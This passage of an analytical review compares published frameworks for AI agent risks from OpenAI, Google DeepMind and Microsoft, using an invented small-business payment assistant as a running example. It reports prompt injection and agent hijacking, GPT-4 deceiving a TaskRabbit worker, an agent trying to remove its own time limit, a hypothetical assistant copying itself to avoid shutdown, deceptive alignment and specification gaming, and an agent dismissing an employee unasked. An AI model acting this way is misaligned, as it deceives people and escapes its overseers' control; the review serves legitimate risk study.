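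The joiner's bookkeeper is an example of the second harm, labour displacement. Older software automates routine work, but agents could also automate work that used to require someone who knew the context or could deal with surprises. Some workers may lose their jobs, and others may keep theirs but with less security because their skills are no longer rare. Shavit and colleagues add that agents might help workers retrain and give small firms expertise they could not otherwise afford, but large firms can run more agents and own more data to train them on. The paper doesn't estimate how many people would gain or lose, so it doesn't establish which effect would be larger.

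The third is a shift in the balance between attack and defence. People who defend computer networks still do much of the work by hand, and can keep up partly because attackers are also human and limited in number. If agents automated attacks but not defence, there could be far more attacks than defenders can handle. If defence were easier to automate, networks would become safer. Shavit and colleagues don't predict which will happen. OpenAI argues in a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that AI is giving defenders an advantage that may be brief, and asks governments to help them use it.

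Correlated failures, the last of the four, occur when many agents fail together or in the same way. Systems trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, and an attack on one often works on others. In the paper's example, a company's loan-approval chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, and a few employees handle those cases. If the company receives 1,000 applications a day, they handle ten. When something unusual makes the chatbot fail every time, they face all 1,000, and loan approvals stop. It would have been hard to justify the cost of extra staff beforehand, because ten cases a day don't keep anyone very busy.

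Almost all the agents in the AI Agent Index depend on the same three families of models, so a fault in one family could affect many companies at once. The companies wouldn't necessarily all fail together, because deployers add different instructions and tools, and some keep humans as backup. But dependence on a few models makes the fourth impact more plausible than it was in 2023, when few companies used agents.

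### Authors, advisers and grants

The paper, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, has 16 authors, all from OpenAI. The published document lists Alex Beutel as one of them, but the company's web page lists Andrea Vallone instead. The authors thank 24 people for advice, feedback and comments. Some of the 24 worked on other expert lists, and at least two, Vallone and Christina Kim, worked at OpenAI.

Shavit and colleagues describe no workshop, survey, interviews or systematic search of the literature. The best account of their method comes from the talk, where Shavit said they imagined an agent going wrong and then asked what people could reasonably have done to prevent it. This resembles failure analysis in engineering, but without a description of the system to work through part by part, so the result depends on which accidents they thought of. Their examples are mostly about shopping, scheduling,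 software and office work.

Shavit also said that the practices were meant to be obvious to anyone with experience of building or using AI systems, and that "they should not surprise anybody". This is sensible for a standard, since people are unlikely to accept blame for ignoring advice they had never heard. But it is a poor way to find harms, because a harm that only a few specialists worry about, or that has no familiar remedy, is unlikely to lead to an obvious practice.

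The open questions make up for some of this. Shavit and colleagues follow each practice with questions they could not settle, 35 in all. Eight concern interruptibility, more than any other practice, and two concern traceability. One asks how automatic monitors could watch for harms that nobody yet knows about. The questions are useful to researchers, but the practices are still some way from being standards. For instance, Shavit and colleagues advise deployers to test an agent thoroughly, then say that nobody knows how much testing is enough.

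OpenAI's call for proposals, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000. It opened on 14 December 2023 and closed on 20 January 2024. Anyone could apply, though OpenAI particularly wanted academic, non-profit and independent researchers. Shavit reported that by April 2024 OpenAI had awarded a number of grants and was waiting for results.

The funding terms favoured some harms over others. Seven of the eight areas of interest repeat the names of the paper's seven practices, so the headings that OpenAI's staff had chosen influenced what outside researchers could get paid to study. The eighth area covers the indirect impacts along with "other effects not discussed in the paper". OpenAI wanted projects of three to eight months, preferably with results that could influence development within about a year. A project of that length suits a study of how to design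 an approval screen, but is much too short to observe the delayed harms that Chan and colleagues had described earlier in 2023.

### Can a developer write its own standards?

Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that two subjects are missing from their seven practices. One is how to protect agents from attackers who hijack them. They expected this to be a significant challenge that would need new practices, but proposed none, even though they named vulnerabilities as one of three sources of trouble, along with failures and abuses. Requiring approval for changes to bank details might still have saved the joiner's £2,400, but only if the joiner had noticed that the new account was wrong.

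"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also leaves out model training. It explains that techniques were changing too quickly for anyone to settle on best practices, and that developers could not reliably predict a model's behaviour from their training choices. Both reasons were good in 2023. But only developers train models, and OpenAI was a developer. Of the seven practices, only default behaviour falls mainly on developers, and deployers carry out most of the rest. OpenAI also deploys its own models in ChatGPT, so those practices apply to it too. Still, a deployer such as a small software firm might reasonably object that the company with the most influence over the model had written a list of duties mainly for others.

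A common worry about such documents is that a company will choose harms it can manage without giving up its plans. The method described in the talk seems to favor such harms, because it starts with an accident and looks for a reasonable precaution. It would produce no practice for a harm that can be prevented only by not building the product. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which came out about a year later, proposes not building the most autonomous systems. Shavit and colleagues suggest keeping agents away from weapons but do not consider whether some classes of agent should not be built. They discuss the advantages of large firms as users of agents, but omit a harm included in a paper they cite, the growing power of the companies that build AI.

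However, "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" is unusually frank. It states that its practices are not enough to remove the risks of the AI systems of the day, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones, and that AI developers can't and shouldn't answer the open questions alone. It also suggests holding developers, deployers and users responsible for what an agent does even after they have lost control of it, which could be very expensive for OpenAI. And it describes agents that copy themselves to other computers, which a company trying to hide alarming possibilities would probably have left out.

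However, it is easy to be frank when no one has to act, and the paper commits OpenAI to none of the practices and avoids the legal term "standard of care" for them. So the worry seems largely justified for the safeguards and less so for the harms. Shavit and colleagues name serious dangers, including some that reflect badly on their own industry, but they offer only warnings and open questions about the dangers that lack a manageable remedy.

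Shavit thought reputation could help enforce the practices, because users annoyed by an agent's expensive mistakes can tell others. He imagined a review website like Yelp for agents. This could work for plane tickets, but it would do much less for the bookkeeper or for a stranger cheated by someone else's agent, since neither chose the product.

Developers have also been inconsistent in publishing evidence. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents in the AI Agent Index have their own published safety evaluations. Two of the four, ChatGPT Agent and Codex, are from OpenAI, so the company has a better record here than most. Staufer, the index's lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that developers publish reassuring general frameworks but little of the evidence needed to understand the risks, and calls this "a weaker form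 of safety washing".

### Later developer frameworks

In August 2025 Anthropic published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. It has five principles: keep humans in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align it with human values and expectations, protect privacy, and secure the agent's interactions with other systems. The first two closely match OpenAI's practices on approval, interruption and legibility. As in the 2023 paper, the harms appear mainly in examples. In one, an agent asked to organise some files deletes what it takes to be duplicates and rearranges everything else. In another, an agent learns of a confidential decision in one department and mentions it while helping a different department.

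The second example shows a real difference. Shavit and colleagues treat privacy mostly as something that monitoring might endanger, whereas Anthropic says the agent itself can leak secrets because it remembers them from one task to the next. Anthropic also covers both subjects that Shavit and colleagues left out. It describes how attackers use prompt injection and how its own software detects it. It also discusses agents that act against their users' interests, though it admits that it has not worked out how to measure this reliably.

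But the Anthropic framework is narrower in other ways. It does not cover lost jobs, adoption races, correlated failures or who should pay when something goes wrong. Anthropic does not describe how it chose the five principles and names no outside advisers. Many of the examples show how Anthropic's own products already follow the principles, which makes the framework both more concrete and more promotional than the 2023 paper.

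A follow-up, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), returns to the problem of users who approve everything without reading. Anthropic's coding agent can now show a whole plan for approval before it starts, so the user makes one careful decision instead of dozens of hasty ones. The company also reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is some evidence that an agent's default behaviour can add checks that users don't make themselves, although it doesn't show that Claude stops at the right moments. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards guarantee nothing, and that companies test their agents by their own methods without independent verification.

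OpenAI has put some of its 2023 suggestions into products. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), its always-on personal agents, called dots, follow rules that users set, and a separate check takes place before they act. The rules and the check are versions of the 2023 practices on limiting actions and automatic monitoring.

The company has also changed its mind about training. The 2023 paper considered agents mainly once they were at work for a customer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. A safety case is an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI admits that it can't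 yet make one as rigorous for AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise starts with containing models during research before turning to their use inside and outside the company.

Some of the duties are no longer voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI asked governments to require developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control, and added a fourth party, the companies that host and run models for others.

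## Google DeepMind's 2024 study of AI assistants

Gabriel and colleagues published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* in April 2024, four months after OpenAI's paper on practices for governing AI agents. In 20 chapters, they asked how advanced AI assistants, which barely existed at the time, might affect their users and everyone else.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines an advanced AI assistant as an agent that people can talk to in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, in line with what the user expects. An assistant that people can ask to pay their bills qualifies, but a program that trades shares without talking to anyone doesn't. Harmful assistants also count, because the definition is based on what an assistant is for and doesn't require it to do any good.

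### Sociotechnical speculative ethics

Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They take ethics to include what people ought to build at all, as well as how to prevent harm. The work is speculative because they have to imagine many of the systems. They also want it to be empirically rigorous, which means reasoning from the best available evidence about the present to likely futures.

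"Sociotechnical" means studying the technology together with how people behave when using it and the institutions around them. No single finding would be enough to judge the joiner's assistant properly. An engineer might find that it reads invoices accurately, a psychologist that the owner stops checking its work after a month, and an economist that bookkeepers across the country are losing hours.

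Few people know all these subjects, so groups of specialists, ethicists, engineers and designers divided the work. Five people wrote the chapter on safety, for example, and three wrote the one on access. The authors asked outside experts for feedback but describe no procedure for choosing the topics or settling disagreements between groups.

Dividing the work by topic probably produces more detail than a single team could manage, but the groups can easily miss a harm that falls under none of their topics. The groups also drew on earlier lists. Laura Weidinger and Renee Shelby, who led the two taxonomies described in the first section, are both among the authors. The access chapter, which Shelby co-wrote, uses the concept of quality-of-service harms from her taxonomy.

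### Twenty risks in three groups

The paper closes with 18 opportunities, 20 risks and 24 recommendations. The risks fall into three groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Alignment, safety and misuse | An assistant may work against its user's interests or against society's, impose its developers' values on other people, help criminals and propagandists, or fall victim to attacks |
| Human-assistant interaction | An assistant may manipulate its user for someone else's benefit, hold back the user's personal development, offer a relationship so free of friction that the user withdraws from other people, or reveal private information. Users may believe it has feelings, depend on it emotionally, depend on it materially, or trust it too much |
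| Society | Assistants may fail to coordinate, weaken social ties, spread misinformation by telling people what they want to hear, enable new kinds of disinformation campaign, displace workers, deepen inequality and damage the environment |

The study covers both of the joiner's problems, while neither 2023 list covered both. The theft counts as an attack, and Gabriel and colleagues give the example of malicious instructions in an email that the assistant reads. The bookkeeper's case falls under displaced workers. They saw only limited evidence that assistants would reduce the total number of jobs, but thought it plausible that some activities would need fewer people.

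*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* doesn't rank its 20 risks or estimate how likely each one is. It describes all of them as things that may or could happen, although some already had. By April 2024, users had tricked chatbots into ignoring their safety rules, but failures of coordination between assistants were still a prediction. The list would have been more useful if it had labeled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", as the language-model taxonomy did.

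### Four parties to alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on the right instructions or values. In the study's chapter on alignment, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe it as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. This is broader than the common view that an aligned assistant does what its user wants. Gabriel and Keeling point out that users may want to harm other people, and that companies have aims of their own, such as keeping customers.

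Among four parties, there are 12 possible pairings of one that gains and one that loses. Gabriel and Keeling count six of these pairings as misalignment, along with two cases in which one party loses and no other gains. The joiner's assistant could go wrong in all eight ways.

| Who gains | Who loses | What the joiner's assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | Exaggerate the danger of late fees, because its score depends on how many payments the joiner approves |
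| Assistant | Society | Persuade the joiner, for the sake of the same score, to spread a false rumour that banks are about to freeze accounts |
| User | Society | Help the joiner bury the council in objections to a rival's new workshop |
| Developer | User | Steer the joiner towards a more expensive subscription |
| Developer | Society | Make payment fraud easier everywhere, because its developer released it half-tested to beat a competitor |
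| Society | User | Pass all the joiner's letters to the police in the name of national security |
| Nobody | User | Break down and delete the order book |
| Nobody | Society | Give worse service to customers who write in dialect |

Gabriel and Keeling discuss two other combinations and set them aside. In the first, strong privacy protection might benefit users but deprive the developer of valuable data, which can be bad for business without wronging anyone. In the second, a user might frustrate the assistant's own goals, but Gabriel and Keeling assume the assistant has no moral standing, so this doesn't matter morally.

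Working through the combinations helps an author find cases they might otherwise miss, such as society gaining at the user's expense, but that case has no entry of its own among the 20 risks. The chapter also leaves out an assistant that gains at its developer's expense, even though the safety chapter describes a hypothetical assistant that runs illicit copies of itself on other computers while researchers at its developer are ready to shut it down.

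The scheme also has no obvious place for an attacker. The thief who takes the joiner's £2,400 is not the assistant, the user or the developer, and it would be strange to call the theft a gain for society. The list includes attacks because a different group wrote a chapter on malicious uses. So only some of the categories come from the scheme, and the rest come from the choice of chapter topics.

Much also depends on how people interpret "disproportionately". If the joiner saves a wage and the bookkeeper loses one, people will disagree about whether the assistant has favoured the joiner too much. Gabriel and Keeling want such questions settled by principles, including laws and rights, that come out of fair public deliberation. Without agreed principles, the scheme helps people identify who gains and who loses, but not decide whether anyone has done wrong.

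### Material dependence

A user depends materially on an assistant when giving it up would leave the user worse off, whatever the user feels about it. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a healthcare programme that helps people find their way around cities, because an assistant already does this well. The developer then withdraws the assistant, perhaps because it loses money or the regulations change. The user has neither the assistant nor a place on the programme, and may be worse off than if the assistant had never existed.

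Gabriel and colleagues base their moral argument on the imbalance of power between developers and users. A developer can make a decision that upends a user's life at little risk to itself. Companies mostly owe duties to their shareholders, but doctors and therapists owe a duty of care to the vulnerable people who rely on them. Gabriel and colleagues don't claim that the same rules apply to software companies, but they argue that the reasons for those rules plausibly do once people need an assistant for essential parts of life. At the least, they say, a developer that ends a service should take steps to protect the people who depended on it. Developers should also find out what users need, and stay out of sensitive fields such as mental health if they lack the competence to meet those needs.

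This argument is strong, but its evidence is rather weak. The chapter's real-world example is Replika, a companion chatbot whose maker, Luka, discontinued certain features in early 2023. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, report that the update left many users devastated, and that one compared it to a partner being "lobotomized". The case shows that changing a service can hurt people who rely on it. But these users lost a companion, not help with an essential task, so their reliance was closer to emotional dependence.

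The update also introduced safeguards against erotic role play. A developer's duty to keep a service going can therefore conflict with its duty to make the service safer, and the authors give no rule for choosing between the two.

People without disabilities can also develop material dependence on an assistant. If the joiner lets the bookkeeper go and the assistant becomes unavailable two years later, nobody at the firm will know how the accounts work.

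### Coordination failures

Assistants can also cause trouble when each serves its user well. In the chapter on cooperation, Rita and Robert plan dinner together, and each asks an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. Suppose the town has one restaurant of each kind. Eating together is worth 2 to the person who gets their preferred food and 1 to the other, and eating apart is worth nothing to either.

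If Rita's assistant books the Japanese restaurant a split second before Robert's assistant acts, Robert gets a payoff of 1 if he accepts and 0 if he refuses. His assistant will sensibly accept, and Rita gets her way because her software was faster. The assistants that serve their users best will be those that commit fastest and most firmly. Over time Robert may come to trust Rita less, and neither may realise that the assistants are to blame. Gabriel and colleagues admit that this hardly matters for a dinner. It would matter more if Rita and Robert were elected representatives who had left their assistants to divide public money between education and social care.

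Larger groups face collective action problems, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but each person can gain by being the exception. For example, if every patient's assistant reserves three appointments at a clinic and cancels two at the last minute, each patient has more choice but the clinic always looks full. Laws can deal with some of these problems, because developers can build a legal rule into every assistant. Solving others depends on unwritten norms, and the chapter gives the example of whether to buy a ticket for a firework display that is perfectly visible from the street. People often pay because they care what their neighbours think, but an assistant that considers only its user's interests doesn't have that reason to buy a ticket.

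The study gives two real cases. In the first, automated software buys tickets and resells them at a profit, at the expense of ordinary buyers. The second took place on 6 May 2010, when American share indices lost a trillion dollars of value between 2.32pm and 2.47pm, then regained most of it within 20 minutes. Many experts blame trading algorithms that reacted to one another's sales by selling more, until an automatic "circuit breaker" paused the market.

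The crash is good evidence that programs can together cause damage that none of their owners wanted. The ticket software is a weaker example because it does what its owners want and harms other people. Neither case involves assistants that negotiate for ordinary users, and such assistants might behave better. Gabriel and colleagues note that these assistants could make promises that others can verify, or search through far more possible agreements than people have time to consider.

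### Accidents

The safety chapter uses "accident" to mean an AI system doing something its designers did not intend. It separates accidents from misuse and from structural risks, where the system works as intended and the outcome is still bad. The two main causes of accidents are capability failures and goal failures. In a capability failure, the assistant lacks a skill it needs, because its training never required that skill or the skill breaks down in a new situation. In a goal failure, the assistant is highly capable but pursues the wrong goal.

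Goal failures can come from faulty feedback, which the chapter calls specification gaming. This is much the same as the reward hacking that Chan and colleagues described, and the chapter cites a collection of around 70 examples. An assistant can also learn the wrong goal from correct feedback, which the chapter calls goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, so nothing in the training distinguished getting the coin from going right. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the right.

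Something similar happened with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Researchers gave it ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the right response was to ask the user for the missing numbers. They then gave it 6 + 2, and it replied, "What's 6?"

The next example is hypothetical. An assistant learns to schedule its user's meetings in restaurants, because the user likes them. When a pandemic begins, the user would rather stay away, but the assistant keeps trying to arrange restaurant meetings. It lies about how well a vaccine works, and the user goes to a restaurant and falls ill.

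The real examples are harmless and the harmful one is invented, so the argument needs evidence that an assistant would lie to achieve a goal. The chapter has one relevant case, in which testers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to get help from a worker on the website TaskRabbit with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This makes the scheduler story more believable, although the testers had set up the task and GPT-4 had not misunderstood its goal.

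The two kinds of goal failure have different remedies. Developers can reduce specification gaming by correcting the feedback. With misgeneralisation the feedback was right, so they have to find new situations in which the assistant goes wrong, and it is hard to think of them all. The hardest case would be deceptive alignment, in which an assistant behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The authors wrote in April 2024 that nobody had yet observed this, but they proposed looking for it, partly by studying a model's internal workings for signs of deception.

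### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

Philosophers had argued about this way of working long before AI assistants. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, criticised the ethics of nanotechnology, especially the debate about whether it would free people from the limits of their bodies and minds. He noticed that writers often began a sentence with something that might happen and ended it with a consequence that needed attention now, forgetting the "if". For example, it is legitimate to ask whether withholding immortality would be murder if people ever learned to stop ageing, but some enthusiasts treated anyone who questioned the research as an accomplice to murder.

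Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not waste on implausible futures while real developments need their attention. He contrasted these debates with the response to global warming, where nobody called for an ethics of life under water. People first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real or at least highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it.

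He also distrusted extrapolation. At one workshop, participants noted that paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and suggested they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Gabriel and colleagues argue similarly that the rapid growth of models and investment is good reason to expect rapid progress in assistants.

*Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008) replies most directly, arguing that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. An unlikely outcome can also be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. Gabriel and colleagues point out that worries about future AI led researchers to train models on human feedback, which can also reduce harmful answers from present models.

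Nordmann's list of suspect speculations included the claim that criminal law would have to hold machines responsible if they gained more agency. He also objected to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. AI agents were on sale within two decades, so he was wrong to treat machine agency as a distraction, but he had reason to doubt what others concluded from it. Air Canada failed to shift the blame to its chatbot, and although that was a civil case, it suggests that the speculators had predicted the technology better than its legal consequences.

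The chapter on cooperation is a fair test of both sides, because it depends on people letting assistants deal with one another on a large scale. When announcing the study, Gabriel and colleagues asked readers to imagine millions of assistants interacting on people's behalf, and added that this might soon be part of everyday life. In the chapter, its authors write that the network of assistants and people "will certainly be highly complex", and infer that there is ample opportunity for runaway processes like the 2010 crash. They no longer treat widespread use as an "if", which is the shift Nordmann complained about.

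Nordmann's charge of waste is less convincing here. The chapter's advice is to measure effects on society, build circuit breakers, be sceptical of safety claims made before release, and perhaps give regulators the power to reverse a deployment. Most of this would also help with trading programs and ticket software, which already exist, so the work would have been worth doing even if nobody had ever let an AI assistant act for them. His objection therefore counts heavily against the chapter's confidence about the future, but much less against its advice.

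### Blind spots and the evaluation gap

Gabriel and colleagues say that their paper probably has blind spots, because most of its authors are subject experts using foresight methods. To address this, they recommend participatory methods that include the people whom assistants affect. Researchers who study non-experts have since taken up this suggestion in various ways. Gabriel and colleagues also recommend experiments to test the paper's many empirical conjectures, such as the idea that human-like assistants make users easier to manipulate.

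The access chapter includes an example of a problem that experts can miss. In a 2021 study, speakers of African-American Vernacular English said they changed how they talked so that voice assistants would understand them. This made the assistants appear to work, so the problem was harder for developers to detect. The developers could have learned about it by asking users, but probably not by thinking more about the technology.

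Gabriel and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in the testing of AI assistants. They distinguish three levels of testing: what the system itself can do, what happens when a person uses it, and what happens to society when many people do. Most existing tests are at the first level, but many of the 20 risks appear only at the other two.

At the first level, for example, a tester checking for misinformation can count how many of an assistant's statements are false. At the second, the tester has to find out how many of those false statements users believe, and at the third, whether false beliefs become more common as more people use assistants. An assistant could score well on the first test and badly on the second if its rare mistakes were unusually persuasive.

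The gap has practical causes. Studies of users take time, money, participants and skill in designing experiments, which some AI developers lack. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that teams already testing whether products are easy to use could run these studies. Some harms are also hard to define precisely enough to measure, and they found few adequate tests for manipulation or for inappropriate relationships with an assistant. Material dependence would also be hard to measure, because researchers would have to follow users for months and then find out how they managed without the assistant.

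An expert list can show the gap because it includes harms that nobody is measuring. But developers are more likely to fix what they test, so a listed harm without a test may get little attention for years. The authors also accept that better tests would never cover everything, because some failures are unforeseeable and some measurements would invade users' privacy. They therefore want developers to record accidents, give people who are harmed a way to seek redress, and build systems that can be changed or withdrawn.

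### From assistants to agents

The three lead authors wrote about the subject again in *Nature* in 2025, with James Evans of the University of Chicago. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* is only a few pages long and doesn't formally revise the list of 20 risks. It broadens the subject to agents in general, including robots, and relies more on real incidents. The most relevant new one involves an AI research assistant that tried to rewrite code to remove its strict time limit. Unlike the boat in the racing game, this agent could alter the conditions of its own task, which makes the worries about goal failures in the 2024 chapter look better founded.

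The paper also proposes, as a starting point, that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. The 2024 recommendations had no such rule. The paper concedes that the law is sometimes silent or ambiguous, for instance when an anxious user describes symptoms and the agent could offer either general information or something close to a diagnosis. The rule would not have protected the joiner, who could legally have paid a false invoice.

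The study's advice on dependence is more specific than before. It says developers should be open about how long a service will last, let users take their data elsewhere, and acknowledge a duty of care to people who invest emotionally or financially in an AI companion. It illustrates the danger with a short story by Ted Chiang, in which people struggle to preserve childlike AI agents after the company behind them ends its support. The story explains the problem well but adds nothing to the evidence from Replika.

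They offer no new case on coordination, but suggest technical standards that would let agents work together, and perhaps "regulatory agents" to monitor the others. They do not separately discuss job losses, unequal access or environmental damage, each of which had a chapter or a large part of one in the 2024 study.

Closing the evaluation gap is now the first of the authors' three next steps. They ask developers to rely less on fixed benchmarks and more on tests that resemble real use, including attacks on agents in closed environments and randomised controlled trials of how long-term agent use affects people. They also want an industry-wide system for reporting incidents, which could eventually replace some of the imaginary cases with real ones.

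## Microsoft's failure list before and after a year of testing

Microsoft's AI Red Team published a list of agent failures in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026, after a year of attacking agents already in use. A red team tests a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave, with the owner's permission. No comparable check has been reported for the other lists described so far, so Microsoft's two versions are the best available evidence of how well a group of experts predicted the ways agents fail.

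### Interviews, consultation and testing

In 2019 Microsoft published one of the technology industry's earliest lists of failures in traditional AI systems. Microsoft says its red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) described what the team had learned. All 26 of them later wrote the agent taxonomy with one other person, Adam Fourney.

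For the taxonomy, Bryan and colleagues started with the World Economic Forum's broad definition of agents as "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals." They interviewed outside practitioners who were building agents or frameworks for building them. They then consulted colleagues in Microsoft Research, Microsoft AI, Azure Research, Microsoft Security, the Microsoft Security Response Center, the Office of Responsible AI, the Office of the Chief Technology Officer and several groups that were building agents. At this stage they wanted to know what agents were and might become, not how they fail.

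Next they broke agents down into five capabilities, each a likely place for failures:

- autonomy, or making decisions and acting on them to achieve an objective;
- environment observation, or taking in information about the surroundings;
- environment interaction, or changing those surroundings;
- memory, or keeping information about the user, the task or anything else useful;
- collaboration, or working with other agents.

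The joiner's assistant has the first four. It decides when to pay, reads the email, moves the money and keeps bank details on file, but it works alone.

Bryan and colleagues then looked for failures by attacking existing agents, reviewing code and threat models, and consulting Microsoft's specialists in security and responsible AI. To cover agents that nobody had built yet, they talked to researchers working on new designs and read published research.

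Microsoft gives the steps in a different order on the web page that announced the list. It says there that the team first catalogued failures from its own red teaming, then asked colleagues to "vet and refine" the result, and finally interviewed outsiders to polish it. The order matters because people who see a nearly finished list will mostly suggest corrections. Both accounts could be true if the team interviewed the same people again, but Microsoft doesn't say that it did. It also hasn't published how many people it interviewed, what it asked them or which entries they suggested. The whitepaper thanks 19 people for useful discussions but doesn't identify any of them as interviewees.

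### Failure mode and effects analysis

Bryan and colleagues call their work a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In the classical version of this method, analysts list how each part of a system could fail and what the effect would be. They then score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen) and detectability (how hard it would be to catch the failure before it did damage). Multiplying the three scores gives a number that helps engineers decide what to fix first.

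Microsoft doesn't work through an example. The one below is invented, including all the scores, and applies the method to the joiner's assistant.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant accepts false bank details | A thief gets £2,400 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| The assistant becomes unavailable after the bookkeeper has left | Nobody can do the accounts | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 |
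| The assistant pays an invoice twice | The firm has to ask for its money back | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| The assistant misreads an amount | The supplier complains about being underpaid | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

The joiner should deal with false bank details first. If the firm starts phoning suppliers before paying into any new account, the detectability score might fall from 7 to 2 and the product from 168 to 48. Having no one who can do the accounts would then be the most urgent problem.

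The scores are only judgements, and multiplying them can hide important differences. A failure that would bankrupt the firm but almost never happens might score 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 6 for detectability. Their product would be 60, the same as for paying an invoice twice.

Bryan and colleagues published no scores for severity, occurrence or detectability, and they don't say whether they calculated any. They do compare a few failures in words. For example, they expect impersonating an agent to do less damage than taking one over, and they describe prompt injection as potentially the most significant failure.

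They also give little information about effects. The whitepaper defines eight, including user harm, loss of trust and loss of knowledge. But six of the ten failures it classes as new have the same six effects, so the effects don't help readers rank those failures. For the 17 failures it classes as already familiar, it lists no effects and only explains why agents make each one more dangerous. One effect, an agent having an impact outside its intended environment, isn't attached to any failure. The published result is therefore closer to a catalogue of failure modes than to a full FMEA, though the team may have done more of the analysis in private.

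Publishing scores wouldn't necessarily have been better. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), another taxonomy of agent failures, rates severity but describes its ratings as illustrative judgements that nobody has validated. The ratings reflect how far a harm could spread, whether people could reverse it, how autonomous the agent was and whether anyone could detect the failure in time. They leave out how often a failure happens, which a year of testing could have helped to measure.

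### Twenty-seven failures in four cells

Bryan and colleagues placed their 27 failures in a grid that separates safety failures from security failures, and novel failures (unique to agents) from existing ones. A security failure damages the agent's confidentiality, availability or integrity, meaning that secrets get out, the system stops working or somebody tampers with it. A safety failure typically harms users or society. The list includes existing failures that matter more in agents than in other AI systems. The examples in the table follow the whitepaper's scenarios.

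| Cell | Failures | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, safety | 4 | **Organisational knowledge loss:** a firm hands its financial records to an agent, then can't produce its accounts when the provider goes out of business. **Harms of allocation:** an agent that manages calendars around the world favours staff in the United States, so people elsewhere get worse working hours. |
| Novel, security | 6 | **Agent injection:** an attacker adds ten agents to a group that decides by consensus, and all ten vote the same way. **Agent impersonation:** an attacker's agent has the same name as a trusted one and receives its work. |
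| Existing, safety | 7 | **Parasocial relationships:** a vulnerable user falls in love with an agent and feels a loss when an update resets its personality. **Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent:** a user lets an agent send an email without being able to see that it contains a sensitive document. |
| Existing, security | 10 | **Excessive agency:** a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. **Incorrect permissions:** an agent with access to confidential staff records reveals them to people who shouldn't see them. |

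The novel failures aren't necessarily the most serious, since prompt injection isn't one of them. All six novel security failures are likely to occur in systems with several agents, so they pose little threat to the joiner, who has only one agent.

The line between safety and security isn't always clear either. The example of the agent that dismisses the employee would fit just as well under safety, because nobody attacks the agent. The line between novel and existing failures can be just as unclear, and the user loses data in a safety example of each kind. In the novel one, an agent deletes everything in a database to make room for new entries, because it was told to keep adding them. In the existing one, a user tells an agent to "get rid of" a record and it deletes the whole table.

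Organisational knowledge loss is the most original of the safety entries, because the lists from 2023 and 2024 have no separate category for it. It resembles what Gabriel and colleagues call material dependence, but their main example is a person who loses an essential service, while Microsoft is concerned with an organisation that forgets how to do its own work. Bryan and colleagues expect damage to relationships as well as skills if agents attend meetings and deal with one another on their employers' behalf. They add that a firm worried about losing its knowledge may feel unable to leave its supplier. The loss could also make approval less meaningful, since staff who no longer understand the accounts can't properly judge a payment even if the agent gives them all the details.

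The entry's place in the novel column is questionable, because the whitepaper calls it a subset of overreliance, a problem people already had with other AI systems. The entry is still useful, because a security team that considered only how an attacker could get into the firm's accounts would miss the risk that nobody there could still prepare them.

Bryan and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. They left out failures that agents inherit from the underlying models, unless the failure changes when the model is part of an agent.

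### An experiment with an email assistant

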